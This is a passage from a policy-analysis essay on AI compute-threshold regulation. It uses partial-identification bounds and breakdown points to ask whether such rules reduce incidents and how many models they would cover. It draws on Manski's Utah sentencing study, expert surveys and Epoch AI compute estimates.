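| The rule never causes an incident | 0 to 0.20 | 0.10 to 1 | −0.02 + 0 − 0.60 = −0.62 | −0.02 + 0.08 − 0.06 = 0 |
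| Covered models are at least as risky as uncovered ones | 0 to 0.10 | 0.20 to 1 | −0.02 + 0 − 0.60 = −0.62 | −0.02 + 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.10 |
| Covered models are at least as risky, by at most 15 points | 0 to 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.35 | −0.02 + 0 − 0.21 = −0.23 | −0.02 + 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.10 |
| Coverage is unrelated to risk | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.02 + 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.10 | −0.02 + 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.10 |
| Covered models are at most as risky as uncovered ones | 0.10 to 1 | 0 to 0.20 | −0.02 + 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.10 | −0.02 + 0.40 − 0 = 0.38 |

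The first assumption is that the rule never causes an incident, so any model that has an incident under the rule would also have had one without it. Among uncovered models, 20 per cent had an incident without the rule, so no more than 20 per cent would have one under it. Among covered models, 10 per cent had an incident under the rule, so at least 10 per cent would have had one without it. The top of the range for the rule's effect on incidents falls to zero. Economists call this a monotonicity assumption, because the rule can change outcomes in only one direction. It excludes harm by assumption and does not show a benefit. It is also a stronger assumption than it looks, since a weak safety rule made products less safe in the model of Laufer and colleagues.

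We could instead assume that covered models are at least as risky as uncovered ones, both with the rule and without it. A threshold that picks out the largest models makes this plausible, because they tend to be the most capable. If 10 per cent of covered models have an incident under the rule, then at most 10 per cent of uncovered models would have one under it. If 20 per cent of uncovered models have an incident without the rule, then at least 20 per cent of covered models would have one without it. The whole range for the rule's effect is now below zero, which means the rule reduced incidents, because the covered models were at least as risky as the rest and still had fewer. Adding back the assumption that the rule never causes incidents would not change this range.

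The bottom of the range is still −0.62, because no assumption yet limits how much riskier the covered models might be. A bounded-variation assumption sets such a limit by stating the most that two quantities can differ. If covered models are at most 15 percentage points riskier than uncovered ones, then between 20 and 35 per cent of them would have had an incident without the rule, and the largest possible reduction shrinks from 62 points to 23.

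If coverage is unrelated to risk, as it would be if officials chose the covered models by lottery, the range narrows to a single figure, the raw difference between the two rates (−0.10). An analyst who simply compares covered and uncovered models makes this assumption, whether or not they state it. The assumption is hard to believe for a compute threshold, because lawmakers chose the threshold to single out models they thought were riskier.

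The opposite assumption, that covered models are no riskier than the others, can also be defended. The largest companies can afford the biggest safety teams, and several published safety frameworks before any law required them. Under this assumption, the effect lies between −0.10 and 0.38. The smallest possible benefit when covered models were assumed to be riskier, −0.10, is now the largest. The records that implied a benefit under the earlier assumption are therefore also consistent with the rule doing considerable harm.

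### How wrong an assumption can be

Readers may ask why a limit is set at, say, 15 points rather than 10 or 25. An analyst can avoid defending a particular number by finding the breakdown point, which is how far an assumption can fail before a conclusion stops holding.

Suppose the risks of covered and uncovered models differ by at most d in either direction, under either regime. The effect is highest when u is 0.10 + d and v is 0.20 − d, which gives

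−0.02 + 0.4 × (0.10 + d) − 0.6 × (0.20 − d) = −0.10 + d.

By the same reasoning, the lowest effect is −0.10 − d, as long as d is no more than 0.10. If the groups differ by up to 5 points, the effect lies between −0.15 and −0.05. If they differ by up to 10 points, it lies between −0.20 and 0. The conclusion that the rule reduces incidents therefore has a breakdown point of 10 percentage points. If the rule did nothing and covered models would have been 10 points safer anyway, the records would be the same.

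A smaller difference between the groups is enough to overturn a stronger conclusion. The claim that the rule lowers the incident rate by at least 5 points holds only if the groups differ by no more than 5 points. The breakdown point for the direction of the effect equals the raw gap between the two incident rates, so a gap of 30 points would be much harder to explain away than a gap of 10.

Experts may find a breakdown point easier to discuss than a probability. They only have to judge whether the large developers could plausibly have been at least 10 points safer even without the rule, not estimate the exact difference. A loose limit also helps a little when nobody will accept a tight one. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) includes calculations that allow observed and unobserved outcomes to differ by up to 50 points in either direction. In the invented example, that limit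 would narrow the range from [−0.62, 0.38] to [−0.44, 0.22].

### Juvenile sentencing in Utah

In 1998, Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin used this method to study whether locking up young offenders makes them more or less likely to offend again, a question that had divided criminologists for years. One school held that delinquency is a symptom of an underlying problem, which the state can treat by confining offenders in a residential facility. Another held that confinement makes young people think of themselves as delinquents and puts them among other delinquents. Experiments that sentence children at random are hard to carry out. According to Manski, most researchers had instead assumed that judges sentence at random among offenders with the same recorded characteristics.

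Utah's records covered all 13,197 male offenders born from 1970 to 1974 whom a court had convicted before age 16. Judges had confined 11 per cent of them. Within two years of sentencing, 77 per cent of the confined offenders and 59 per cent of the others had offended again. If judges had sentenced at random, this difference would mean that confinement raised reoffending by 18 percentage points.

With no assumption about the judges, the effect on reoffending of confining everyone instead of no one lies between about −0.55 and 0.45, using the rounded shares. Manski and Nagin then tried two accounts of how judges choose. In the first, judges give each offender the sentence that makes reoffending least likely. Judges confined 11 per cent of offenders, and 23 per cent of those stayed out of trouble, so confinement can have helped at most 0.11 × 0.23, or about 2.5 per cent, of all offenders. Confining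 the offenders whom judges spared could have led many more than that to reoffend, so the range runs from about −0.03 to 0.36.

In the second account, which Manski and Nagin called skimming, judges sort offenders into higher and lower risk and confine the higher-risk ones. This is mathematically the same as assuming that covered AI models are at least as risky as uncovered ones. The high rate of reoffending among confined offenders may then be due to which offenders the judges picked, and the effect of confinement on reoffending lies between −0.55 and 0.18.

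Manski and Nagin narrowed both ranges by assuming that offenders in different court districts respond to a given sentence in the same way, even though their judges sentence differently. Each district then gives its own range, and the true effect must lie inside all of them. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put a treatment's survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If their patients would respond alike, the survival rate must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, and the second and third doctors' records set those limits even though the first doctor's range is the narrowest.

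As Tabarrok presents them, the Utah results differ by how often an offender had come before the juvenile justice system. A positive number means confinement increases reoffending.

| Earlier referrals | Offenders | No assumptions | Judges minimise reoffending | Judges confine the higher-risk | Judges minimise reoffending; districts respond alike | Judges confine the higher-risk; districts respond alike |
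|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,406 | −0.48 to 0.52 | −0.02 to 0.50 | −0.48 to 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.46 | −0.43 to 0.03 |
| One | 2,719 | −0.65 to 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.65 to 0.07 | 0.07 to 0.19 | −0.59 to −0.08 |
| Two or more | 3,072 | −0.65 to 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.13 | −0.65 to 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.06 | −0.62 to −0.11 |

Without the assumption about districts, the two accounts of judges suggest opposite effects, but neither excludes zero. With it, they contradict each other. If judges minimise reoffending, confinement increases it in all three groups. If judges confine the higher-risk offenders, confinement reduces reoffending in both groups with earlier referrals and can do little harm in the third. For offenders with two or more referrals, the first account puts the effect between 0.02 and 0.06, a range of four percentage points, while the second gives a range entirely below zero. A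 narrow range can therefore be as wrong as a single figure if its assumptions are false.

Tabarrok concludes that the findings follow much more from the assumptions about sentencing than from the data. This improved the debate, because two criminologists who disagreed about confinement could now see that they should be arguing about how judges decide, which can be studied.

A compute threshold is more like the judges who confine higher-risk offenders, because it applies to every model above a certain size, whether or not the legal duties would do any good. The European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold leaves more room for case-by-case judgement. Even so, assuming that officials always choose well would narrow the range of possible effects less for the invented AI rule than it did for Utah. If every model were under the regime that made an incident less likely for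 it, at least 20 per cent of the uncovered models would have incidents under the rule and at least 10 per cent of the covered ones would have them without it. The effect would lie between −0.54 and 0.32. This range is wide because the rule covers 60 per cent of models and nine in ten of those had no incident, so the rule might have prevented many incidents. Confinement in Utah had less room to prevent reoffending, because judges confined few offenders and most of those offended again.

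### Listing assumptions in words

Nobody seems to have published layered bounds for an AI law yet. The nearest work on AI policy lists assumptions in words. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analyses five American proposals for governing advanced AI. The proposals came from OpenAI, a group of civil-society organisations, a team of 24 scholars, four United States senators, and the California legislature. The governor vetoed the California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, a year before SB 53 became law.

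For each proposal, the CSET researchers recorded why it would govern AI, what it would govern, who would do the governing, and how. They then asked what would have to be true for these four elements to work together. For example, a proposal that gives a task to auditors assumes that there are auditors who can do it. The researchers marked which assumptions several proposals share and which belong to only one.

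All five proposals assume that disclosures by AI companies are useful. Three other assumptions each appear in four proposals: that government has enough technical talent for jobs such as setting standards, that outside auditors have the capacity and access to examine AI systems, and that developers can turn high-level guidance into practice. Three proposals treat incident-reporting frameworks as necessary, although Narayanan and colleagues note that such frameworks are not standardised or widely used. There is much less agreement about which techniques reduce risk. The CSET researchers advise policymakers to work on the shared assumptions first, because spending on auditors or government expertise would help several proposals at once.

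This is useful advice for a legislature that has not yet chosen a policy, and the method needs no data on outcomes. But it can't show how much the conclusion depends on each assumption. In the invented example, the sign of the effect is settled by the claim that covered models are at least as risky as the others, and not by the claim that a rule never causes incidents, though the latter sounds important. One has to do the calculation to see this. The CSET lists also don't cover whether the developers under a rule would have been safer or riskier than the others without it. A proposal can succeed either way, so the question doesn't come up when listing the conditions for success, but it is decisive for anyone trying to learn from the records whether the proposal did succeed.

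An assumption is not more likely to be true just because many proposals share it. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a false shared assumption could undermine whole frameworks. They also observe that assumptions depend on one another, as when government oversight requires staff to carry it out, but they leave the analysis of such combinations to others. Layered bounds could provide part of that analysis. An analyst could replace the assumption that "government has sufficient talent" with the share of incident reports that officials can properly examine, and work out what follows if that share is a tenth, a half or nearly all.

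### Whether the ranges are too wide

The complaint that bounds are too wide to use is older than Manski's work. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested that survey analysts calculate the worst error that missing answers could cause. Cochran later played down the idea because the errors were too large to be useful. A legislator might well have the same objection to a prediction that a rule will change the incident rate by somewhere between −62 and 38 points.

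Manski answers that a wide range accurately describes how little the records show. He is right, but the ranges are often narrower and more useful. Rose and Shemtov (2021) revisited prison and reoffending with two decades of administrative data. Using minimal assumptions, they obtained informative bounds on how sentences of different lengths affect the average offender.

The width of the bounds also depends on the question. Legislatures are more likely to argue about moving a threshold than to choose between covering every model and covering none, and most models then have the same duties whichever side wins. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) develops this point for decisions such as whom to test for a disease. If two policies would both leave a patient untested, nobody learns whether that patient is ill, but this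 doesn't affect the difference in accuracy between the policies. Putting bounds on each policy separately and then subtracting would count that uncertainty twice. Guerdan and colleagues instead put bounds on the difference directly, so the shared unknowns cancel.

Suppose the legislature in the invented example is deciding whether to extend coverage from 60 per cent of models to 70 or to 80 per cent, and that 20 per cent of the models in each extra tenth now have incidents. Let s and t be the shares of models in the first and second extra tenths that would have incidents under the rule. The overall rate would be 0.12 + 0.1s with 70 per cent coverage, which could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.22, and 0.10 + 0.1s + 0.1t with 80 per cent, which could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30. Because s is the same number in both formulas, it cancels when the first rate is subtracted from the second. The difference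 is −0.02 + 0.1t, which lies between −0.02 and 0.08. Subtracting the two ranges without accounting for the shared s would give a wider range, from −0.12 to 0.18. The correct range is a tenth as wide as the one for covering everything or nothing. It still includes zero, but the legislature now knows that choosing 80 per cent coverage over 70 could prevent incidents at no more than 2 per cent of models.

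Some researchers avoid wide ranges by asking a narrower question. They might compare models just above 10^26 operations with models just below it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. At best, this would show the rule's effect near the threshold, and little about its effect on a model ten times larger. Supporters of such designs call them a "credibility revolution" because they avoid the sweeping assumptions of older economic models. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, objects that they sacrifice relevance for certainty, and quotes Tukey's preference for "an approximate answer to the right question". Such designs can, however, be combined with bounds. Chen, Flores and Flores-Lagunes (2016), in *Going beyond LATE*, studied Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The usual method gives a single estimate for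 people whose participation depends on some outside nudge. Chen and colleagues bounded the effect for the whole population by assuming that training moves average outcomes in one direction within certain groups, and that some groups would do better on average than others.

### Who chooses the layers

Manski concedes that credibility is subjective, and that analysts who agree on the logic may disagree about the assumptions indefinitely. A critic can fairly say that layered analysis only moves the judgement from the model to the choice of layers. That choice can also mislead readers. The last row of the table for the invented rule assumes that covered developers are the safer ones. Without that row, the ranges would seem to close in steadily on −0.10, and a reader might take this for mounting evidence that the rule works, even though every row is based on the same records.

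An honest analyst therefore also lists the opposite of any assumption about direction, and gives breakdown points for the main conclusions. Data can occasionally help the analyst choose between assumptions too. If two of the doctors had survival ranges that did not overlap, their patients could not all respond alike, and the analyst would have to drop the assumption that they do. But the records in the invented example could never refute the claim that covered models are riskier, or the claim that they are safer. Manski notes that an analyst can hold on to such an assumption forever, demanding that others disprove it, without making a logical error.

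Those who prefer probabilities have a better argument here, because bounds cannot represent an assumption that is probably true. Suppose an expert is 90 per cent sure that covered models are at least as risky as the others. The analyst must either treat this assumption as certain or leave it out, which ignores a belief the expert may have good reasons to hold. The analyst could attach odds to each layer, but would then need a credible source for them. Bounds do show the expert clearly that the rule might be doing harm if the assumption is wrong.

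### Possibilities nobody has listed

In *A System of Logic*, John Stuart Mill warned that several theories may fit the known facts, and that there are probably others which "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Dominitz and Manski accept that their own approach has a similar limit, because decision theory requires the analyst to specify the possible states of the world beforehand and so deals with what they call "known unknowns".

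For a yes-or-no outcome, the range with no behavioural assumptions is less vulnerable to Mill's warning than the alternatives are. An analyst who averages several models of behaviour has to think of each one first. The range from −0.62 to 0.38 requires no such list, because the share of AI models with an incident must lie between 0 and 1 whatever developers do. The danger grows as assumptions are added. Assuming that covered models are at most 15 points riskier rules out every mechanism that would make them 20 points riskier, including those nobody has imagined.

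Even the widest range depends on assumptions that have nothing to do with who is riskier. One is that the recorded incident rates are the true ones, although developers may miss incidents or choose not to report them. Another is that a covered model would have the same outcome if all its rivals were covered too. Manski points out that a full-scale programme may work differently from a small one when people affect each other, and AI developers plainly do. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were more likely to take risks after a rival had done so. If companies behave similarly, covering the remaining 40 per cent of models could make the first 60 per cent safer as well. An analyst who allows for any interaction of this kind can no longer use the recorded rates to predict outcomes under full coverage or none, and the range goes back to −1 to 1.

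Calculating these bounds also requires an outcome with a maximum value. Whether a model has a serious incident can be recorded as zero or one, but deaths and damage have no natural upper limit. Manski shows that when an outcome can be arbitrarily large, data alone cannot bound its average under a policy, because a few unseen cases could outweigh all the others. An analyst who wants to bound the number of deaths must therefore assume a maximum, and for a catastrophe the result will depend heavily on that choice. Counting incidents avoids the problem but gives an accident that kills one person the same weight as one that kills thousands.

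## How developers respond to a compute threshold

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the rule covered 60 per cent of models. Nobody can know that share in advance under a compute threshold, because developers choose how much compute to use and may take the threshold into account. An analyst therefore needs a range for coverage before putting bounds on anything that depends on it.

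How much room developers have to avoid a compute threshold depends on how closely training compute tracks what a model can do. If less compute always means a weaker model, a developer that stays under the threshold to avoid the law also ends up with a less dangerous product. But if developers can reach the same capability with far less compute, they can escape the law's duties without making their models less dangerous.

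### Compute as a proxy for risk

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. They start from scaling laws, which link the compute used to train a model to its loss, a measure of its prediction error. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because more people will rely on it. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold mostly spares small companies.

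Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use a threshold as an initial filter. A developer that crossed it would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards the model needs. They think capability tests are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, take much the same position and add that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

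Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, made the opposing case in a 2024 essay, which Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises for policymakers. Besides compute, capability depends on the quality of the training data, the model's design and the work developers do after the main training run. Risk also depends on factors such as where people use the model and how much safety work went into it. Cohere contrasts compute with measures such as low birth weight, which have a direct and well-documented link to harm. It warns that developers might game a compute threshold instead of addressing the risks.

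Part of Cohere's evidence is that small models often match or beat large ones. Aya 23 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But a compute threshold is a number of operations, and training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 150 billion parameters and 0.4 trillion tokens needs half as much. A comparison of model sizes alone therefore can't show that compute is a poor guide to capability.

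Cohere also wrote in July 2024 that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used to train AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 had already taken about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the European threshold.

The objection has grown stronger since then because of inference, the running of a trained model to answer a request. A developer can get better answers from a model without further training by letting it reason for longer, or by having it draft several answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European threshold, the revoked American executive order of 2023 and the British arrangements all leave out inference. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, though a training threshold is still useful for deciding which models to look at.

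Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, answer that training compute still matters a great deal. For any given amount of inference compute, a model with more training compute tends to perform better. Even so, with more inference compute, a model just below the threshold may now do what once required a model well above it.

Which operations to count is also disputed. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, and leave out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. They reasoned in 2024 that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, and that other companies often do it. They also reported that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The European and American rules count at least some of this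 later work, and that choice looks better now that developers put more of their effort into it.

Some people would avoid these difficulties by regulating companies instead of models, for example based on their research spending. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures. They argue that the distinctive risks come from the models' characteristics, while the companies building them vary considerably. A company-level trigger could burden a large firm with harmless models and miss a small firm with a dangerous one.

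The case for regulating the company rather than the model is that a single training run is a small part of what a developer does. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and it puts the company's spending on research compute at about $5 billion that year and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A developer can redesign one model to stay under a compute threshold, but hiding a $4 billion increase in spending would be much harder. Lawmakers have also tried combining compute with financial measures. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 applied to models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The later state laws pair compute with revenue instead.

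### What experts think of thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports expert views on these questions from autumn 2024. Researchers from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 people and asked them to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of those invited, 166 took part, though many skipped some statements.

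| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Compute thresholds alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Thresholds can fall victim to Goodhart's Law | 1.20 |
| Companies above a compute threshold should carry out further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Compute thresholds should help identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
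| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The lukewarm 0.28 reflects divided opinion. Experts disagreed more about whether any threshold should use training compute than about any other statement in the survey. On using compute to flag systems for scrutiny, respondents from private companies averaged −0.17 and everyone else 0.79. People in industry may know better than outsiders how weakly compute is related to risk, or they may dislike a rule that their employers would have to follow. We can't determine which from the ratings. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and 26 wanted other kinds of threshold alongside it.

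The statement about Goodhart's Law is the most relevant to predicting what developers will do. The law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Respondents clearly think this can happen to thresholds, but Schuett and colleagues did not ask how many developers would change their plans or by how much.

### Three accounts of what developers do

On one account, developers ignore the threshold because the paperwork costs little compared with training. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about a third of the compute needed to reach the American threshold. A company that spends more than this on one model may be unwilling to make it less capable to avoid a reporting duty. If so, coverage will grow as training compute grows.

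Another account is that developers adjust only when their planned compute is slightly above the threshold. A company planning a model with 1.1 times the threshold could cut the training run by a tenth and lose very little capability. A company planning ten times the threshold would have to cut its run by 90% and lose far more. Even the first company would not stay below the threshold for long, because frontier compute doubles about every six months, and a developer that keeps its compute fixed for a year ends up with a quarter of the compute of a rival that keeps pace. On this account, companies behind the frontier would keep a few models outside the law, each for a short time.

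Critics worry most that developers will shift towards methods the count misses, getting their improvements from better data or from more computation when people use the model. The number of covered models could then fall while capability kept rising. Heim and Koessler doubt that deliberate avoidance can achieve much, because less compute means a weaker model for a given design and training method. They regard efficiency gains as gradual progress that would happen anyway. Arnold and Bernardo also think training compute is hard to circumvent, but they see models derived from other models as a real obstacle.

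Different accounts can be true of different companies, and the evidence for telling them apart is poor. Developers have good commercial reasons to improve their data or let their models reason for longer, with or without a law, so an outsider cannot infer a developer's motive from its use of these methods.

### Counting the models above the line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models, released or announced by mid-2025, that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It names 22 others that it believes are below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. Accepting all 33 estimates would put the total between 33 and 55.

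Epoch rates its confidence in each estimate. Only nine are high-precision, in most cases because Epoch could use the model's parameter count and the amount of training data. Another 14 are low-precision and ten are speculative. Rejecting the speculative estimates gives a range of 23 to 55 models, and trusting only the high-precision ones gives a range of 9 to 55. These ranges are for a past count of well-known models, so they don't include uncertainty about how developers will behave.

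When a developer gives too little information, Epoch often estimates a model's compute from its scores on standard tests. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would explain the new model's scores. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

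The same difficulty arises at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so an outsider could not tell from it whether the model passed the threshold.

The training compute of newer models is even harder to estimate. Epoch does not use test scores to estimate it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because these models spend extra computation on each answer and so may score higher than their training alone would explain. It has to infer their training compute from the developer's resources and the likely size of the underlying model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are now the least transparent, and that companies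 increasingly withhold the number of parameters and the size of the training data, which outsiders need for the simplest estimate.

### A smaller flagship

Even with exact compute figures, an analyst could not tell why a developer chose them. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, counting only the final training run. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the month the European duties began. Someone looking only at the dates might conclude that OpenAI trained a smaller model because of the law.

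Epoch gives a technical explanation rather than a legal one. OpenAI had found that it could improve its models faster through post-training, the work that follows the large initial run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You offers a commercial reason. He believes OpenAI was dismayed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. The European rule also gave OpenAI little reason to reduce its compute unless the model would fall below 10^25, since a model at twice the threshold is covered by the same rule as one at six times.

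Avoidance of a threshold may be hard to detect as a departure from the trend, because swings in compute that have other causes could easily hide a law's effect on any one model. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern, but it fell far short for technical and commercial reasons. The fall in compute may have been temporary, since Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more than GPT-4.5 once the company had learnt how to scale up post-training.

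### What French employers did

Economists have measured threshold avoidance in settings with better records. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many firms just below that size and a sharp drop at 50, a pattern economists call bunching.

Researchers can estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers at sizes well away from the threshold. They then compare this estimate with the records. In an invented example, the curve predicts 100 firms with 49 employees, but the records show 150. About 50 firms have probably either held back from growing or under-reported their size.

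The French case supports the account in which developers adjust near a threshold. Some employers clearly respond when a size threshold brings costly duties. Those already close to 50 employees can avoid the duties with a small change in headcount, whereas a firm with 5,000 employees does not shrink to 49 to avoid them.

The size of the French effect does not carry over to compute thresholds. An employer can stop at 49 employees by turning down one applicant, and can stay there for years in a slow-growing market. An AI developer sets the compute for a model in one large decision, and loses far more by not scaling up. Headcount is more like the $500 million revenue test in the state laws than like training compute.

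Bunching would also be much harder to measure among AI models than among French firms. France has many firms at each size near the line, whereas a few dozen models are spread over a wide range of compute. If the smooth curve predicted three models just below 10^26 FLOP and outsiders counted five, the difference might be chance. Errors in the compute estimates would also spread a cluster just under the line to both sides of it. If estimates could be off by a factor of 2.2 either way, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could appear anywhere between about 4 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

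### Forecasts of coverage

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models the thresholds might capture if developers carry on as before. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) first project the total compute available for AI. They assume it grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, a weighted average of one source's estimate of 3.4 and the historical rate of 6.3, with the lower figure given three times the weight. They then assume that developers use 40 per cent of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to inference, experiments and other uses. Finally, they divide the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

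Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on investment in the largest training run. It counts only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set a record on a test, and gives cautious, central and aggressive scenarios.

| Forecast | Threshold | By | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 (90% interval) |
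| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 (90% interval) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 (scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 (scenarios) |

Forecasts of the largest run's compute depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Epoch's central scenario has the compute of the largest run growing 4.6 times a year, while Stanford HAI reports that the compute behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a gap of that size would make the largest run 2.7 times smaller than forecast after three years. Stanford HAI also finds fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Some of that fall could be due to delays in the records, which Epoch considers a possible explanation for an earlier decline.

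Neither forecast accounts for how developers might respond to the law. Kumar and Manning say the rules could make releasing models above the threshold less attractive, in which case their figures would be too high. Their wide intervals come from uncertainty about growth and about how developers divide their compute. Someone who believes that developers avoid thresholds would have to lower the bottom of those intervals.

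These numbers also differ from legal coverage in other ways. European law does not apply to a model that its developer offers only in China, and it may not apply to video generators, but it might apply to a company that modifies someone else's model. The state laws apply as soon as a developer starts training a model above the threshold, so they cover models that the public may never see and that neither forecast counts. Because the duties fall on developers, a company with five large models counts as one covered developer.

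Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year in their central forecast, and between 6 and 35 in the 90 per cent interval. Developers would find this threshold harder to plan around than a fixed one, because it would depend on what their rivals had trained.

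### A range for coverage

An invented example shows how the missing figures and the disputed behaviour combine. Developers plan 30 models for the coming year. Ten are known to be above the threshold and eight below it, and the developers of the other 12 have disclosed nothing. If all the developers carry out their plans, the rule will cover between 10 and 22 models.

Now suppose developers may cut compute to escape the rule. If c is the largest share of its planned compute that a developer would give up, a model can fall below the threshold only if its planned compute is no more than 1/(1 − c) times the threshold. A developer willing to cut compute by half can therefore escape the rule with a model planned at up to twice the threshold. Three of the ten known models are within that limit, so only seven are certain to stay above the threshold. Any of the 12 undisclosed models might already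 be below it or close enough to drop below it, so the total number of models above the threshold could be anywhere from 7 to 22.

Suppose outsiders can then tell that six of the undisclosed models will be far above the threshold, perhaps from the size of the data centres where the developers will train them. Adding those six to the seven makes the range 13 to 22.

| Assumption | Fewest covered | Most covered |
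|---|---|---|
| Developers may cut by any amount | 0 | 22 |
| They cut by at most half | 7 | 22 |
| They cut by at most half; six undisclosed models are far above the line | 13 | 22 |
| They ignore the threshold | 10 | 22 |
| They ignore the threshold; six undisclosed models are far above the line | 16 | 22 |

Every row assumes that the law does not cause any developer to raise its compute above the threshold. The upper figure is the same in every row, because in each one developers might ignore the threshold and the remaining undisclosed models might all be above it.

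The limit of one half is a guess, and developers might be willing to cut compute by more. Suppose that two more of the ten known models are planned at between two and four times the threshold, and that the other five, like the six undisclosed models that outsiders have placed, are at more than four times. By cutting compute by three-quarters, developers could keep any model planned at up to four times the threshold out of the rule. Five known models could then escape, but 11 models would still certainly be covered. On these assumptions, the conclusion that the rule covers at least ten models holds for cuts of up to 75 per cent.

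Developers may be willing to make larger cuts in training compute if they can replace training with methods the count misses, because they lose less by cutting. Someone who thinks this substitution is easy would choose a high value of c, and Heim and Koessler would presumably choose a low one. The calculation therefore represents the disagreement about compute as a proxy for risk with a single number, c, and both sides can see how much it affects the result.

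The range for coverage is different from the range for the law's effect on coverage. If developers cut compute by at most half, and outsiders have not yet estimated where six of the 12 undisclosed models fall, the law could have reduced the number of models above the threshold by anywhere from 0 to 15. The reduction would be 15 if all 12 undisclosed models were planned just above the threshold and escaped it along with the three known models within reach. If outsiders estimate that the six are far above the threshold, the largest possible reduction falls to nine.

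### Which disclosure would help most

In this example, learning from developers the planned compute of the 12 models whose compute is undisclosed would narrow the range far more than settling the argument about behaviour. With cuts of at most half and no models placed, the range runs from 7 to 22 models, a width of 15. Undisclosed compute accounts for 12 of those 15, and uncertainty about the known models near the threshold accounts for the other three. Even if everyone agreed that developers ignore the threshold, the range would still be 12 models wide.

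Asking the 12 developers whether their plans exceed the threshold would only partly settle how many models the rule can cover. If seven say yes and five say no, the maximum falls from 22 to 17. The minimum is still seven, because all seven models planned above the threshold might be close enough to it to escape the rule. If the developers also say whether each plan is more than twice the threshold, and six of the seven are, the range narrows to between 13 and 17.

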